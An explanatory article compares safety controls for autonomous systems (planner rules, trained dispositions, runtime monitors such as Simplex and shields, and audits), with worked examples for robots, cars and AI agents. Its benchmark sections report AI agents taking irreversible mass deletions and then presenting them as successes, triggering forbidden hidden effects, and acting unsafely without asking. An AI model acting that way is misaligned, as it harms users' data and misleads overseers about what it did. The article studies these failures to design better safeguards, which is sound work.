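# Internal and external safety controls for autonomous systems: hard-coded rules, runtime monitors and post-hoc audits compared

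## Where a safety check can sit in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless warehouse trucks, insulin pumps that set their own doses, and software agents that send email on a user's behalf. Engineers add safety controls to limit the harm these systems can do. Some controls are part of the process that chooses the action. Others run in a separate component that monitors this process and can interrupt it. A third kind relies on people to review the records afterwards. A control's position affects how much time it has to work and whether a fault that causes the system to make a wrong choice will also cause the control to fail.

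### The decision loop

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensing produces measurements, and understanding derives more useful quantities from them. For instance, a computer can work out altitude from a barometer's pressure reading once it has corrected for temperature and weather. Measurements and derived quantities together make up the world model, the system's working picture of its surroundings. The system then decides on a course of action and carries it out, which changes the surroundings, and the cycle, called the decision loop, starts again. Software agents have a decision loop too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run on large language models, divides it into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and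 learning. These agents act by calling software tools instead of driving motors.

Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying a pallet down an aisle at 2 metres per second when a worker steps out from behind a rack and stops. Its laser scanner picks up a few points from the worker's legs, but the software that interprets the scan labels them as part of the rack. The planner therefore treats the aisle as clear and keeps the robot at the same speed. The error occurred at the understanding step. The worker is still several metres away, so a correct label on the next pass through the loop would fix the error before anyone is hurt.

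That remains true only while the robot has room to stop. Suppose it takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 0.4 m while reacting and another 1 m while braking, 1.4 m in all. The commit point, the last moment when anything can still stop or undo the action, comes when the gap shrinks to 1.4 m. If the robot never brakes, the harm follows 0.7 seconds later. At half the speed it would need only 0.45 m to stop, which is why speed limits near people are a common safety rule.

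When a worker walks towards the robot, the commit point comes earlier. ISO/TS 15066, the international specification for robots that share space with people, accounts for this with a minimum protective distance. This is the sum of the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, the distance the robot covers in that time, and margins for measurement error. Marvel and Norcross examine the equation in detail and report tests of it in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. The specification also allows for controls that work after the commit point. Of the four techniques listed in the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, only power and force limiting, which caps how hard the robot can hit, permits contact between a moving robot and a person.

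Outside robotics, the commit point can be almost anywhere. A file that an agent deletes may stay in a recycle bin for a month, but an email has usually passed the commit point as soon as the agent sends it.

The robot in the aisle made a reasonable decision from a wrong world model. It could instead have labelled the worker correctly and still squeezed past at full speed because that route scored best. McDermid and colleagues analyse these failures separately, looking first for errors in the world model that could lead to a hazardous decision, and then for decisions that would be undesirable even with a perfect world model. The difference matters for any control because a sound rule gives the wrong answer when it is applied to a wrong world model.

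### Rules, dispositions, monitors and audits

A hard-coded rule is a fixed, human-written constraint on a system's actions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives an example from a nuclear store. An inspector can ask a rover's control program to test the instruction "go to Waypoint X" without moving, and the program reports that it cannot go, because its map puts the waypoint closer to a storage drum than the rules allow. Some hard-coded rules take the place of detection. When a forklift's load blocks its safety scanner, the scanner cannot tell whether anyone is in the way. Robotics and Automation News' *Sick launches AGV forklift safety solution* (2018) describes a system that lets the vehicle keep moving in that state at 0.3 metres per second.

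A trained disposition is a tendency that a model picks up in training, such as declining harmful requests. Engineers have to test how reliably it holds, because it is not written as code they could read.

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the system while it operates and warns, blocks or takes over. A monitor that must approve each action before it takes effect is called a gate. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two gates for robots that run on large general-purpose models: a decision gate that screens plans for meaning and context, and an action gate that keeps the final motor commands within physical limits. A monitor can also hand control to a simpler, more trusted backup controller when it detects danger. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology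 Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) covers both a filter that modifies unsafe commands and a switch to a scripted backup that can also finish the mission.

A post-hoc audit takes place after the system has acted, and examines its records, its behaviour or the system itself. Because audits need evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers may have to treat logging itself as a critical function. They cite the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose failures were hard to demonstrate conclusively. Monitors produce some audit records. For example, the scheme in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) logs each runtime judgment and the constraints in force at the time.

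The term "post-hoc" can be misleading. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses "post-hoc filter" for software that scores a chatbot's answer after the model generates it, then blocks or rewrites the answer. If the filter does this before the user receives the answer, it is a gate rather than an audit.

### Location, power and independence

An internal (some sources say "intrinsic") control is part of the process that chooses the action, and an external ("extrinsic") control is separate from it. Debates about the two tend to conflate three questions whose answers can vary separately: whether the control is part of that process, whether it can stop an action or only warn about it, and whether it is independent of what it checks.

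Some external safety checks can stop a robot, while others can only report a problem. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package for mobile robots, has one of each, both described in its *Collision Monitor* documentation. The Collision Monitor takes sensor data directly, bypassing the route planner, and slows or stops the robot when something comes too close. The Collision Detector works in much the same way but only publishes a message that it has detected something.

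A warning can still lead to a stop if somebody acts on it. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, written for makers of farm equipment, explains that under the new European Union rules an autonomous mobile machine may have a human supervisor who receives its alerts and can stop it. The alert must then come early enough for the supervisor to react before the commit point. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, states that detection alone cannot prevent harm.

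A safety check is less independent the more it shares with the system it checks. The automation company Pilz sells a safety scanner that triggers protective stops and also supplies distance readings to a vehicle's navigation computer. The stop function does not depend on the navigation computer, but both use the scanner, so an undetected scanner fault could affect both.

A safety check can be a separate step and still share nearly everything with the system it checks. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) put GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in charge of a low-cost robot arm and gave it harmful household instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The control software repeatedly asked the model for the next motion towards the user's goal. The model never refused in 15 trials, and it completed the harm in four. Grover then showed the same model the camera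 images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless controls. The experiment was small, with one model and three tasks, and Grover ran the check only on recorded images, not in a live loop. The check is still hard to classify. In a live loop, it would work as a gate, because the question would come before any motion and a "no" would stop the robot. But the model would be checking itself, so a danger it does not recognise would pass both times.

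Full independence may not be achievable for some machines. Bloomfield and Rushby favour surrounding an AI component with simpler guards, so that safety depends as little as possible on trusting the component itself. But they concede that a guard on a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning too. They treat guarding a component and assuring the component itself as two ends of a spectrum.

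### One rule in three places

The rule "never exceed 1 m/s within 3 metres of a person" is a safety property, meaning a rule that something must never happen. A breach can be identified at a definite moment, which makes the rule easy to write down in more than one place.

If the rule is a constraint in the planner, the planner rejects any route that would take the robot past a person too fast. It can look ahead and slow down smoothly or choose another aisle. But it applies the rule only to people in its world model, and in the example above, that model did not represent the worker as a person. The robot would have passed the worker at 2 metres per second, and the planner would have detected no violation.

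When used as a gate, the rule acts on the speed command that the planner has already issued. *Class CollisionMonitor*, from the Robot Operating System (ROS) documentation, lists the desired velocity as the gate's input and stopping, slowing and limiting as its possible actions. In the sample settings of Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor*, the robot slows when at least four scanner points fall within a zone reaching 0.6 m ahead, and stops when they fall within 0.4 m. The gate enforces a cruder rule, to go slowly near anything, because it doesn't need to identify what the points belong to. It would have slowed the robot for the mislabelled worker and would also slow it for a cardboard box.

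The settings have to suit the machine. A stop zone of 0.4 m is too short for a robot that needs 1.4 m to stop, so the scanners that Pilz and ABB describe change their protective zones with the vehicle's speed. The hardware also matters. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* states that its software, which copies the methods of certified scanners, runs on an ordinary processor and has no hard real-time safety certification.

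An audit applies the rule by searching the logs for every moment when the robot was within 3 metres of a person and moving faster than 1 metre per second. *The AI Intervention Layer*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, concedes that such proof is retrospective. An audit cannot slow a robot that has already gone by, but it can show that the whole fleet breaks the rule at one blind corner, which no single robot's planner or gate would reveal. If the logs hold only the robot's own labels, though, the audit will also miss any worker the robot mistook for a rack.

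| Version of the rule | What it works on | What it can do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint in the planner | Possible routes and the world model | Rule out fast routes near people, choose a slower or different one | While the robot is choosing |
| Gate on the motor command | The chosen speed and scanner readings | Slow or stop the robot | After the choice, before the motors respond |
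| Line in an audit | Logs of speed and position | Find breaches and prompt changes to software, layout or permission to operate | Hours to months later, in time for future runs |

### How a check can fail

A false alarm is an intervention against a safe action, as when the robot brakes for a loose strip of plastic wrap. According to the framework for spacecraft autonomy, some guardrail designs tend to intervene when they do not strictly need to.

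A miss is a failure to intervene against an unsafe action. Axelent, a maker of machine guards, gives two ordinary causes in mobile robots: people standing in the sensors' blind spots and operators suspending presence-sensing while the robot docks. Widening a protective zone usually reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

In a common-cause failure, one fault disables both the system and the check meant to catch its errors. *Physical AI* therefore calls for testing safeguards together as well as one by one.

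### The argument against outside checks

In *Governing AI that actually listens*, an opinion piece for an association of privacy professionals, Mavračić argues that central oversight platforms sit outside an agent's reasoning loop and cannot enforce a rule at the moment of decision. Mavračić proposes a layer of executable rules that travels with the agent and allows, blocks or escalates each action, and calls this governance "intrinsic". But a component that approves or blocks what an agent proposes is a gate, even when it runs on the same device. The proposal therefore places the control close to the process that chooses the action, but does not necessarily make it part of that process.

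The general argument is that an unsafe action begins in the process that chooses it, so a check outside that process cannot intervene at the point of failure. On this view, only a control inside the decision loop can prevent the harm. The question is whether that conclusion follows when the error comes well before the commit point, as in the warehouse aisle.

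## The case for building safety into the decision process

In the warehouse aisle, the error arose while the robot was interpreting its scan, before the planner had issued any command. People who want safety inside the decision loop build their argument on errors of this kind. It runs as follows:

1. The failure occurs when the system forms its decision.
2. A check outside the decision process has only the output or the record to go on.
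3. By the time either exists, it may be too late to prevent the harm.
4. So the control that prevents the harm has to be part of the process that forms the decision.

Mavračić gives the example of a medical device that monitors a patient's glucose at 2 a.m. and must decide whether to give insulin. A risk register or a later review cannot change that dose. Mavračić adds that a modern AI system can take thousands of different paths to the same goal, most of which nobody can map in advance. People normally learn the limits of their authority before anyone holds them accountable, and Mavračić thinks an agent should likewise have its rules in a form it can evaluate when it decides.

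Premise 3 is clearly true of the slow controls criticized here, such as registers, dashboards and reviews. The argument is harder to make against a gate, because the premise is false whenever the gate has enough time to work before the commit point.

Self-driving cars provide good evidence for premise 1. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes functional safety, meaning that the hardware and software run without faults, from nominal safety, meaning that the car makes safe decisions when everything is running correctly. A car with no faults can still crash because of bad decision logic.

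The evidence for premise 2 is more mixed. An experiment in *SINGED* (2026) offered AI agents several sources for doing a task, including a counterfeit that did the job but also had a hidden, forbidden effect. Agents delivered a correct result in all 180 trials, but set off the forbidden effect in 27 of them. In another 1,500 trials, agents ran the counterfeit 167 times and completed the task each time. Checking only the finished work would have passed all of these runs. But the effect did show up in the agents' actions. In one example, it was an extra network request, which a monitor on each action could have detected.

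As for premise 3, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a safety audit that found 65 unsafe actions in records of AI agents working on long tasks. None was necessary for the task. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases, and 75% of the actions were irreversible. Many came late in a run, when agents deleted files or freed up resources to keep going.

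### Inherently safer design

Chemical engineers have argued for built-in safety since the 1970s. In a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic material. He first called his approach "intrinsically safer", but the name later became "inherently safer" because "intrinsically safe" already described certain electrical equipment.

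Dennis Hendershot, a process-safety engineer, recounts this history in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and sorts safety measures into four categories. Inherent measures remove the hazard or greatly reduce it. Passive measures limit the harm without any device having to act. Active measures rely on controls and shutdown systems, and procedural measures rely on training and operating rules. Chemical Processing's *Rethink your approach to process safety* gives examples of the first three. Replacing a flammable solvent with water is inherent, a containment dike around a storage tank is passive, and a level switch that stops the pump before the tank overflows is active.

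NEI Magazine argues for inherent measures using the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India, which killed over 2,000 people. The results would have been much less serious if the plant's protective equipment had been in working order, but the plant did not need to store the chemical, methyl isocyanate, at all. Operators could have used it as they made it, with a few kilograms in a pipeline instead of 100 tonnes in a tank. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* identifies a badly engineered bypass as the principal cause of the Flixborough disaster, but says that a smaller stock of flammable material or a more distant control room would have made the consequences much less severe. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, contrasts better design with "bolt-on" protection "that can and does fail".

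How much of this applies to autonomous systems depends on what counts as inherent. Hendershot defines an inherent measure as one so fundamental to the design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process. An email agent that has no way to send messages meets that standard, and so does a robot whose motors cannot exceed walking pace. A speed rule in the planner does not, because it works only if the software runs correctly and the world model is right on every pass through the loop. In Hendershot's scheme it would be an active measure, like a gate. Inherently safer design is therefore a strong argument for removing dangerous capabilities but a much weaker one for moving a rule from a gate into the planner.

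Supporters of built-in safety also call for other protections. In CEP, Hendershot writes that a comprehensive programme needs measures of all four kinds, partly because some hazards cannot be eliminated, such as the flammability that makes gasoline useful. Hendershot's earlier *Inherently Safer Design* (2004) calls the approach the most robust way to address risk but adds that most facilities also need the other protections. As with gasoline, removing the hazard can remove the usefulness. Taking away an agent's ability to send email prevents it from misusing email but leaves it unable to do a job that requires it.

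### A following distance in the planner

When designers can't remove a hazard, they can constrain how the system handles it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules express the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically. The best-known rule sets a minimum following distance.

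On each pass through the decision loop, the planner estimates its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, then calculates the smallest gap that would still let it stop if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. While the real gap is above this minimum, the planner may choose any manoeuvre that keeps it there. Once the gap falls below the minimum, the car must carry out a fixed "proper response". It may accelerate only up to a set limit during its response time, and after that it must brake with at least a set force until the gap is safe again.

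*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, here with simpler symbols:

$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{weak}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{strong}}$$

The rear car is travelling at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to $a$, and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{weak}$. The front car can brake at up to $b_{strong}$.

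Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, and will then brake at no less than 4 m/s². The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 m during its response time, plus 0.25 m from accelerating, and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum gap is the difference, 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s. Most of that gap comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front car. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², 12.8 m would be enough.

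The calculation uses the worst case, so the planner doesn't have to guess what the other driver intends. Using the worst case also allows for proof. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as rules that are mathematically proven to prevent collisions if followed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification, a way of proving properties of a program, to the rule for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. In the second case, both cars share the duty to avoid a crash.

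The guarantee has conditions. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that the safe distance can be calculated only if the response time and the limits on acceleration and braking are known, and that collisions are eliminated only if everyone on the road follows the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that their car will not cause an accident, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it. Incorrect assumptions weaken even that promise. If a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² while the planner still assumes 4 m/s², the car needs a gap of 58.8 m but leaves only 40.4 m.

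RSS answers part of the common objection that hard-coded rules miss cases, because its worst-case calculation covers every way the front car might brake within the stated limits, including ways that no engineer has thought to list. But the calculation covers only what the formula represents. If the front car hits a stationary truck and stops almost at once, it doesn't travel the 25 m of braking distance that the formula assumes, and in the worst case the rear car is still moving at about 14 m/s when it reaches the wreck. Engineers could assume such stops everywhere and keep a gap of 65 m, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue against overly defensive driving of this sort because it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

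Like the warehouse speed rule, this one fails when the world model is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors with redundancy, so that at least two independent subsystems can detect any one object. So even a leading example of safety inside the planner needs some independence in the sensing that feeds it.

They also say that the definition of RSS does not depend on how engineers implement it. The same formula could work in a gate that overrides the planner's command whenever the gap is too small. The proof shows that obeying the rule prevents certain crashes, whether the rule is in the planner or the gate. As in the warehouse, the planner has the advantage of being able to act early, so it seldom needs the emergency response.

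### A limit on expected harm

Many harms have no boundary as clean as a following distance. Designers can instead let a system pursue its goal under a limit on expected harm, meaning the average harm over all the outcomes its behaviour could lead to. Engineers call this constrained optimisation. The system searches for a policy, a way of choosing an action in each situation, that solves:

$$\text{maximise } E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \le d$$

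Here $E[R]$ is the expected reward, $E[C]$ is the expected harm and $d$ is the limit. Designers choose a measure of harm, such as one point for each time a robot bumps into someone, and then set the limit. A common method multiplies harm by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises when expected harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. If this works, the process settles on the policy that earns the most reward within the limit.

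Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver through a busy aisle in 40 seconds, with a 0.3% chance of bumping someone, or take a detour of 70 seconds with a 0.05% chance. The limit is 0.1% per delivery. Always using the aisle would break the limit, while always taking the detour would be safer than required. The fastest policy within the limit is to use the aisle for one delivery in five, which brings the average risk to 0.1% and the average time to 64 seconds. The two routes are equally attractive under this policy if avoiding one bump is worth 12,000 seconds (three hours and twenty minutes) of delivery time.

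If the estimates are right, this keeps the average risk across deliveries within the limit, but it doesn't limit the risk of any single delivery. Each trip through the aisle carries three times the permitted average. Designers who object to that can cap the risk of every trip separately, which rules out the aisle and comes close to a hard-coded rule. The measure of harm also needs care, because counting bumps gives a brushed sleeve the same weight as a broken leg.

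The weakness of this approach is that the robot's estimates can be wrong, as the label was in the example of the mislabelled worker. If the aisle becomes busier and the true chance of a bump there rises to 1%, the robot's average risk rises to 0.24%, but the robot still calculates it as 0.1%.

### Principles and refusals learned in training

An office agent told to "clear out the old reports" gets little help from a distance formula or a penalty for harm, because nobody has written down which reports matter or what would count as harm. For cases like this, developers of language models rely on trained dispositions.

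A developer starts with written principles, or with examples of requests and good responses, and trains the model on answers that fit. Further training may reward answers that a grader judges to follow the principles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the model criticises its own drafts against a list of principles, rewrites them, and then trains on the rewrites. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. The trained model's tendency to refuse, ask a question or choose a milder action is then part of the same computation that produces its plan.

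Training a model to act safely is the most fully internal of the three mechanisms. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls it the deepest layer of defence, in contrast to guardrails imposed from outside. Its appeal is that it may cover cases no rule-writer had in mind. For example, a model that has learned to be careful with irreversible actions may apply that care to an unfamiliar database command.

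Building safety into the decision process offers no guarantee of the kind RSS does. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) states that training makes unsafe actions less likely but, because language models are probabilistic, cannot guarantee that an agent will never violate a particular requirement. Testing is needed to measure how much training reduces the likelihood of unsafe actions.

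### Unsafe decisions with no attacker present

Many tests of agent safety involve an attacker, who might hide an instruction in an email or a web page. All 1,054 basic cases in InjecAgent, an older benchmark, contain an attacker's instruction. Such tests reveal little about what an agent does when everyone involved means well. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered, 87 of which led to actual harm.

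*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 55 tasks without an attacker in a benchmark of 496. In each one, a user makes an ordinary request, but the obvious shortcut is unsafe. The target may be unclear, the records may conflict, or the action may be irreversible. The tasks involve files, databases, calendars, messages, social media and system administration. A safe agent first inspects the situation without changing anything, then narrows the action, asks for clarification or refuses a destructive default.

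In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a separate benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion when the instruction escalated from archiving selected items to deleting everything, then presented the outcome as a success. Three other models made an implausible bank transfer without asking for confirmation.

Li and colleagues ran twelve models as agents, all using the same agent software, OpenClaw. Each ran in an isolated container with working tools, so its actions could actually delete files and change simulated bank accounts. A language model then graded the full record of each run from 0 to 1, following instructions written for that task. A score of 0.5 or less counted as unsafe.

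| Model | Mean safety score (out of 100) | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.0 | 20.0% | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 73.5 | 29.1% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 30.9% | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0 | 34.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.8 | 34.5% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4 | 36.4% | 20 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 65.5 | 36.4% | 20 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 55.1 | 47.3% | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 55.6 | 49.1% | 27 |
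| Kimi-K2.5 | 53.9 | 50.9% | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 43.1 | 60.0% | 33 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.2 | 61.8% | 34 |

These results support the case for internal controls. The tasks contain no malicious text, so a filter that looks for attacks has nothing to detect. And since the tasks and the agent software were the same throughout, the threefold spread between the best and worst models must come largely from the models themselves. Some of the spread may reflect general ability instead of safety training, because an agent that misreads a database can do damage even if it is disposed to act safely.

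The exact ranking deserves less weight. GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 are separated by a single task, worth 1.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the grader and the top scorer. Li and colleagues chose it as grader after a small pilot in which its judgments were the most stable and the closest to human ones. But a model that overlooks a danger while acting may overlook it again while grading. They tested add-on defences on other parts of the benchmark but not on these 55 tasks. A gate that required confirmation before every deletion or payment might have prevented many of the failures.

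Nobody appears to have published scores on these tasks for newer models, and the figures from other tests of those models are not comparable. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screens, and pairs each harmful task with a harmless version. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 took the harmful action in none of its runs on the harmful tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 3.6%. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's figure fell to 0.2%, but 94.7% of those runs reached the step limit without finishing, as did 74.7% of its runs on the harmless versions. *SEAM* therefore does not count the lower figure as evidence of greater safety.

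### Verifying a learned disposition

A low failure rate in a test doesn't establish how rare failures will be in use, and ruling out rare failures takes a huge amount of testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how much for cars. Human driving leads to a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours takes at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Even then, a car that just misses the target has roughly a 37% chance of finishing the test without a fatality. The test also has to start again if anyone changes even one line of the planning software, and retraining a language model can change far more than that.

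A model's disposition can also shift without retraining. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested agents that keep notes from one session to the next. In one experiment, the notes came from harmless sessions in which the user had said to prioritise speed. With these notes in memory, GPT-5.6 took unsafe actions more often in all four comparisons. The smallest increase was from 18% to 30%, and the largest was from 7% to 29%. A developer who tested the model only without notes would have measured the lower rates. Training can have side effects too. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* reports that training a model to follow its user's intent more closely helps it resist instructions hidden in outside content, but makes it more likely to reveal its confidential system prompt when a user asks persuasively.

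For robots, Kim and colleagues conclude that internal alignment improves typical behaviour but cannot replace enforcement that the model cannot bypass. On present evidence, that is hard to dispute for any harm that must never happen. Defenders of internal controls can still reply that enforcement needs a rule, and that many unsafe decisions break no written rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* favours fixed rules outside the model, but says it is unclear whether existing rules cover what real deployments require. If a user tells a system to "clear out the old reports", an outside rule can require confirmation every time, but many users will soon click through without reading. Recognising when a particular folder warrants a question takes judgment about the request.

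They also reply that a model with a better disposition leaves less for any outside check to catch. Suppose a gate stopped nine in ten of the unsafe outcomes in Li and colleagues' 55 tasks with either model. About one unsafe outcome would still get past it with Claude Opus 4.6, and three or four with GLM-4.7-Flash.

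## The case for an independent check at run time

A gate that stops nine in ten unsafe actions is useful only if engineers have good evidence that it works. Supporters of external controls argue that such evidence is much easier to get for a check than for the system it guards. Engineers can verify a small, separate component with one job, even when the guarded system is too large or unpredictable to verify.

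In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Goodloe argues for run-time monitoring of aircraft software that learns. The established ways of approving flight software depend on predictable behaviour, and software that learns isn't predictable enough to qualify. Engineers can instead pair it with a monitor and a conventional backup controller. The proof of safety then depends on the monitor and the backup controller, which must both be trustworthy.

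Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, point out that neural networks can have millions or billions of parameters, and that most methods for proving facts about them do not work on networks that large. A stop rule for a warehouse robot is far smaller, since it only compares one measured distance with one number.

An independent check also makes testing easier. The billion hours of driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated is the time needed if engineers wait for rare accidents to happen on their own. Suppose that a controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and that the monitor and its backup fail to deal with one such command in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives about one accident in 10 million hours, but this is valid only if the check's failures are unrelated to the controller's. To support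 the figure of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which they can stage one after another on a test track.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for this kind of protection is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It works as follows:

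1. The unverified controller, which may be a neural network, proposes the next command.
2. The monitor reads the sensors and works out where that command could take the system before the monitor can intervene again.
3. If the backup controller could still reach safety from all of those states, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, a switch gives control to the backup.

Musau and colleagues compare this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. They also repeat a point from earlier work on Simplex, that a safe switching rule is easy to write if performance doesn't matter, because the system can use the backup all the time. The hard part is letting the higher-performing controller do as much as possible without giving up safety.

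The switch therefore has to happen before the commit point, while the backup can still reach safety, so checking only whether the system is safe now isn't enough. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues call the set of states from which the backup guarantees recovery the recoverable region. The monitor must keep the system inside this region.

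In the original design, engineers have to verify both the monitor and the backup, but a provably safe backup is hard to build for many machines. Mehmood et al. (2021) describe a variant called Black-Box Simplex that doesn't need one. On each pass through the decision loop, the backup supplies a sequence of commands instead of just one. The monitor checks whether this sequence would keep the system safe after the unverified controller's next command, and stores the sequence if so. When a later check fails, the system carries out the stored sequence. The backup can be as complicated as its designers like, but the monitor has more to calculate on every pass, and engineers still have to verify that calculation.

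### A robot that must switch at 12 metres

Consider a robot with a top speed of 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s². The total delay before it starts to brake is 0.2 seconds, which covers the interval between the monitor's checks, the time to process a sensor reading and the time for the brakes to respond. The backup controller does nothing except brake in a straight line. If $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay and $b$ the braking rate, the distance the robot needs is:

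$$d_{switch} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 10 \times 0.2 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 2 + 10 = 12 \text{ m}$$

The monitor must switch to the backup when a stationary obstacle is 12 m away. At this speed, that distance is the commit point.

The barrier certificates that Yang and colleagues use give a way to prove that the rule works. A barrier certificate is a formula that is positive in every unsafe state, and that cannot rise from zero or below to a positive value while the backup is in control. For this robot, with $x$ as the distance to the obstacle, a suitable formula is:

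$$B = \frac{v^2}{2b} - x$$

$B$ is the braking distance minus the room available. While the robot brakes, its speed falls at rate $b$ and the distance shrinks at rate $v$, so

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \frac{v}{b}(-b) - (-v) = 0$$

As the robot brakes, its distance to the obstacle and the distance it needs to stop shrink at the same rate. If $B$ is zero or less when braking begins, it therefore stays zero or less until the robot stops. When the robot is 12 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, $B$ is −2. The robot covers 2 m during the delay, which brings $B$ to 0, and then brakes to a halt right at the obstacle, so a real design would add a margin.

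This three-line proof makes no assumptions about the unverified controller, so it holds whether that controller is a simple route follower or a neural network with a billion parameters. It does depend on the values used for the braking rate and the delay. If a dusty floor cuts the braking rate to 4 m/s² and the monitor still switches at 12 m, the robot hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. At the original braking rate, a delay of 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2 leads to the same impact speed.

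The speed cap also needs protection from the unverified controller. If the controller could push the robot to 12 m/s, the distance would grow to 16.8 m, so the cap belongs in the motor drive or another part that the controller cannot change. With a reliable cap, the monitor doesn't need the robot's speed as an input.

This simple monitor stops the robot earlier than necessary at low speeds. At 5 m/s the robot needs only 3.5 m to stop, but the monitor would still stop it at 12 m. A monitor that measures speed can wait longer, but it relies on a second sensor and has to allow for acceleration during the delay. If the robot can accelerate at 3 m/s², the safe switching distance at 5 m/s is 4.2 m. Each such refinement lets the robot do more work but gives engineers more to verify.

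### Shields for learned policies

A shield applies the same idea to a learned policy by restricting its choice of actions. Designers write down a safety property and a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. Software then computes every state from which the system can satisfy the property forever, and the shield blocks any action that would take the system outside that set.

Suppose a robot is moving along a row of floor cells towards a ledge. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by one cell per step or keep it the same, and it then moves at the new speed. If it brakes as hard as it can from a speed of 3, it moves 2 cells, then 1, then none, so it needs 3 free cells to stop. In general, a robot at speed $v$ needs $v(v-1)/2$ free cells.

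Suppose the robot is at speed 3 with 6 free cells ahead. If it speeds up to 4, it will have 2 cells left and need 6 to stop, so the shield blocks that action. If it stays at 3, it will have 3 cells left and need 3, which is just enough. Slowing down is also safe, so the learned policy may either stay at 3 or slow down. With 5 free cells, the shield allows only slowing down.

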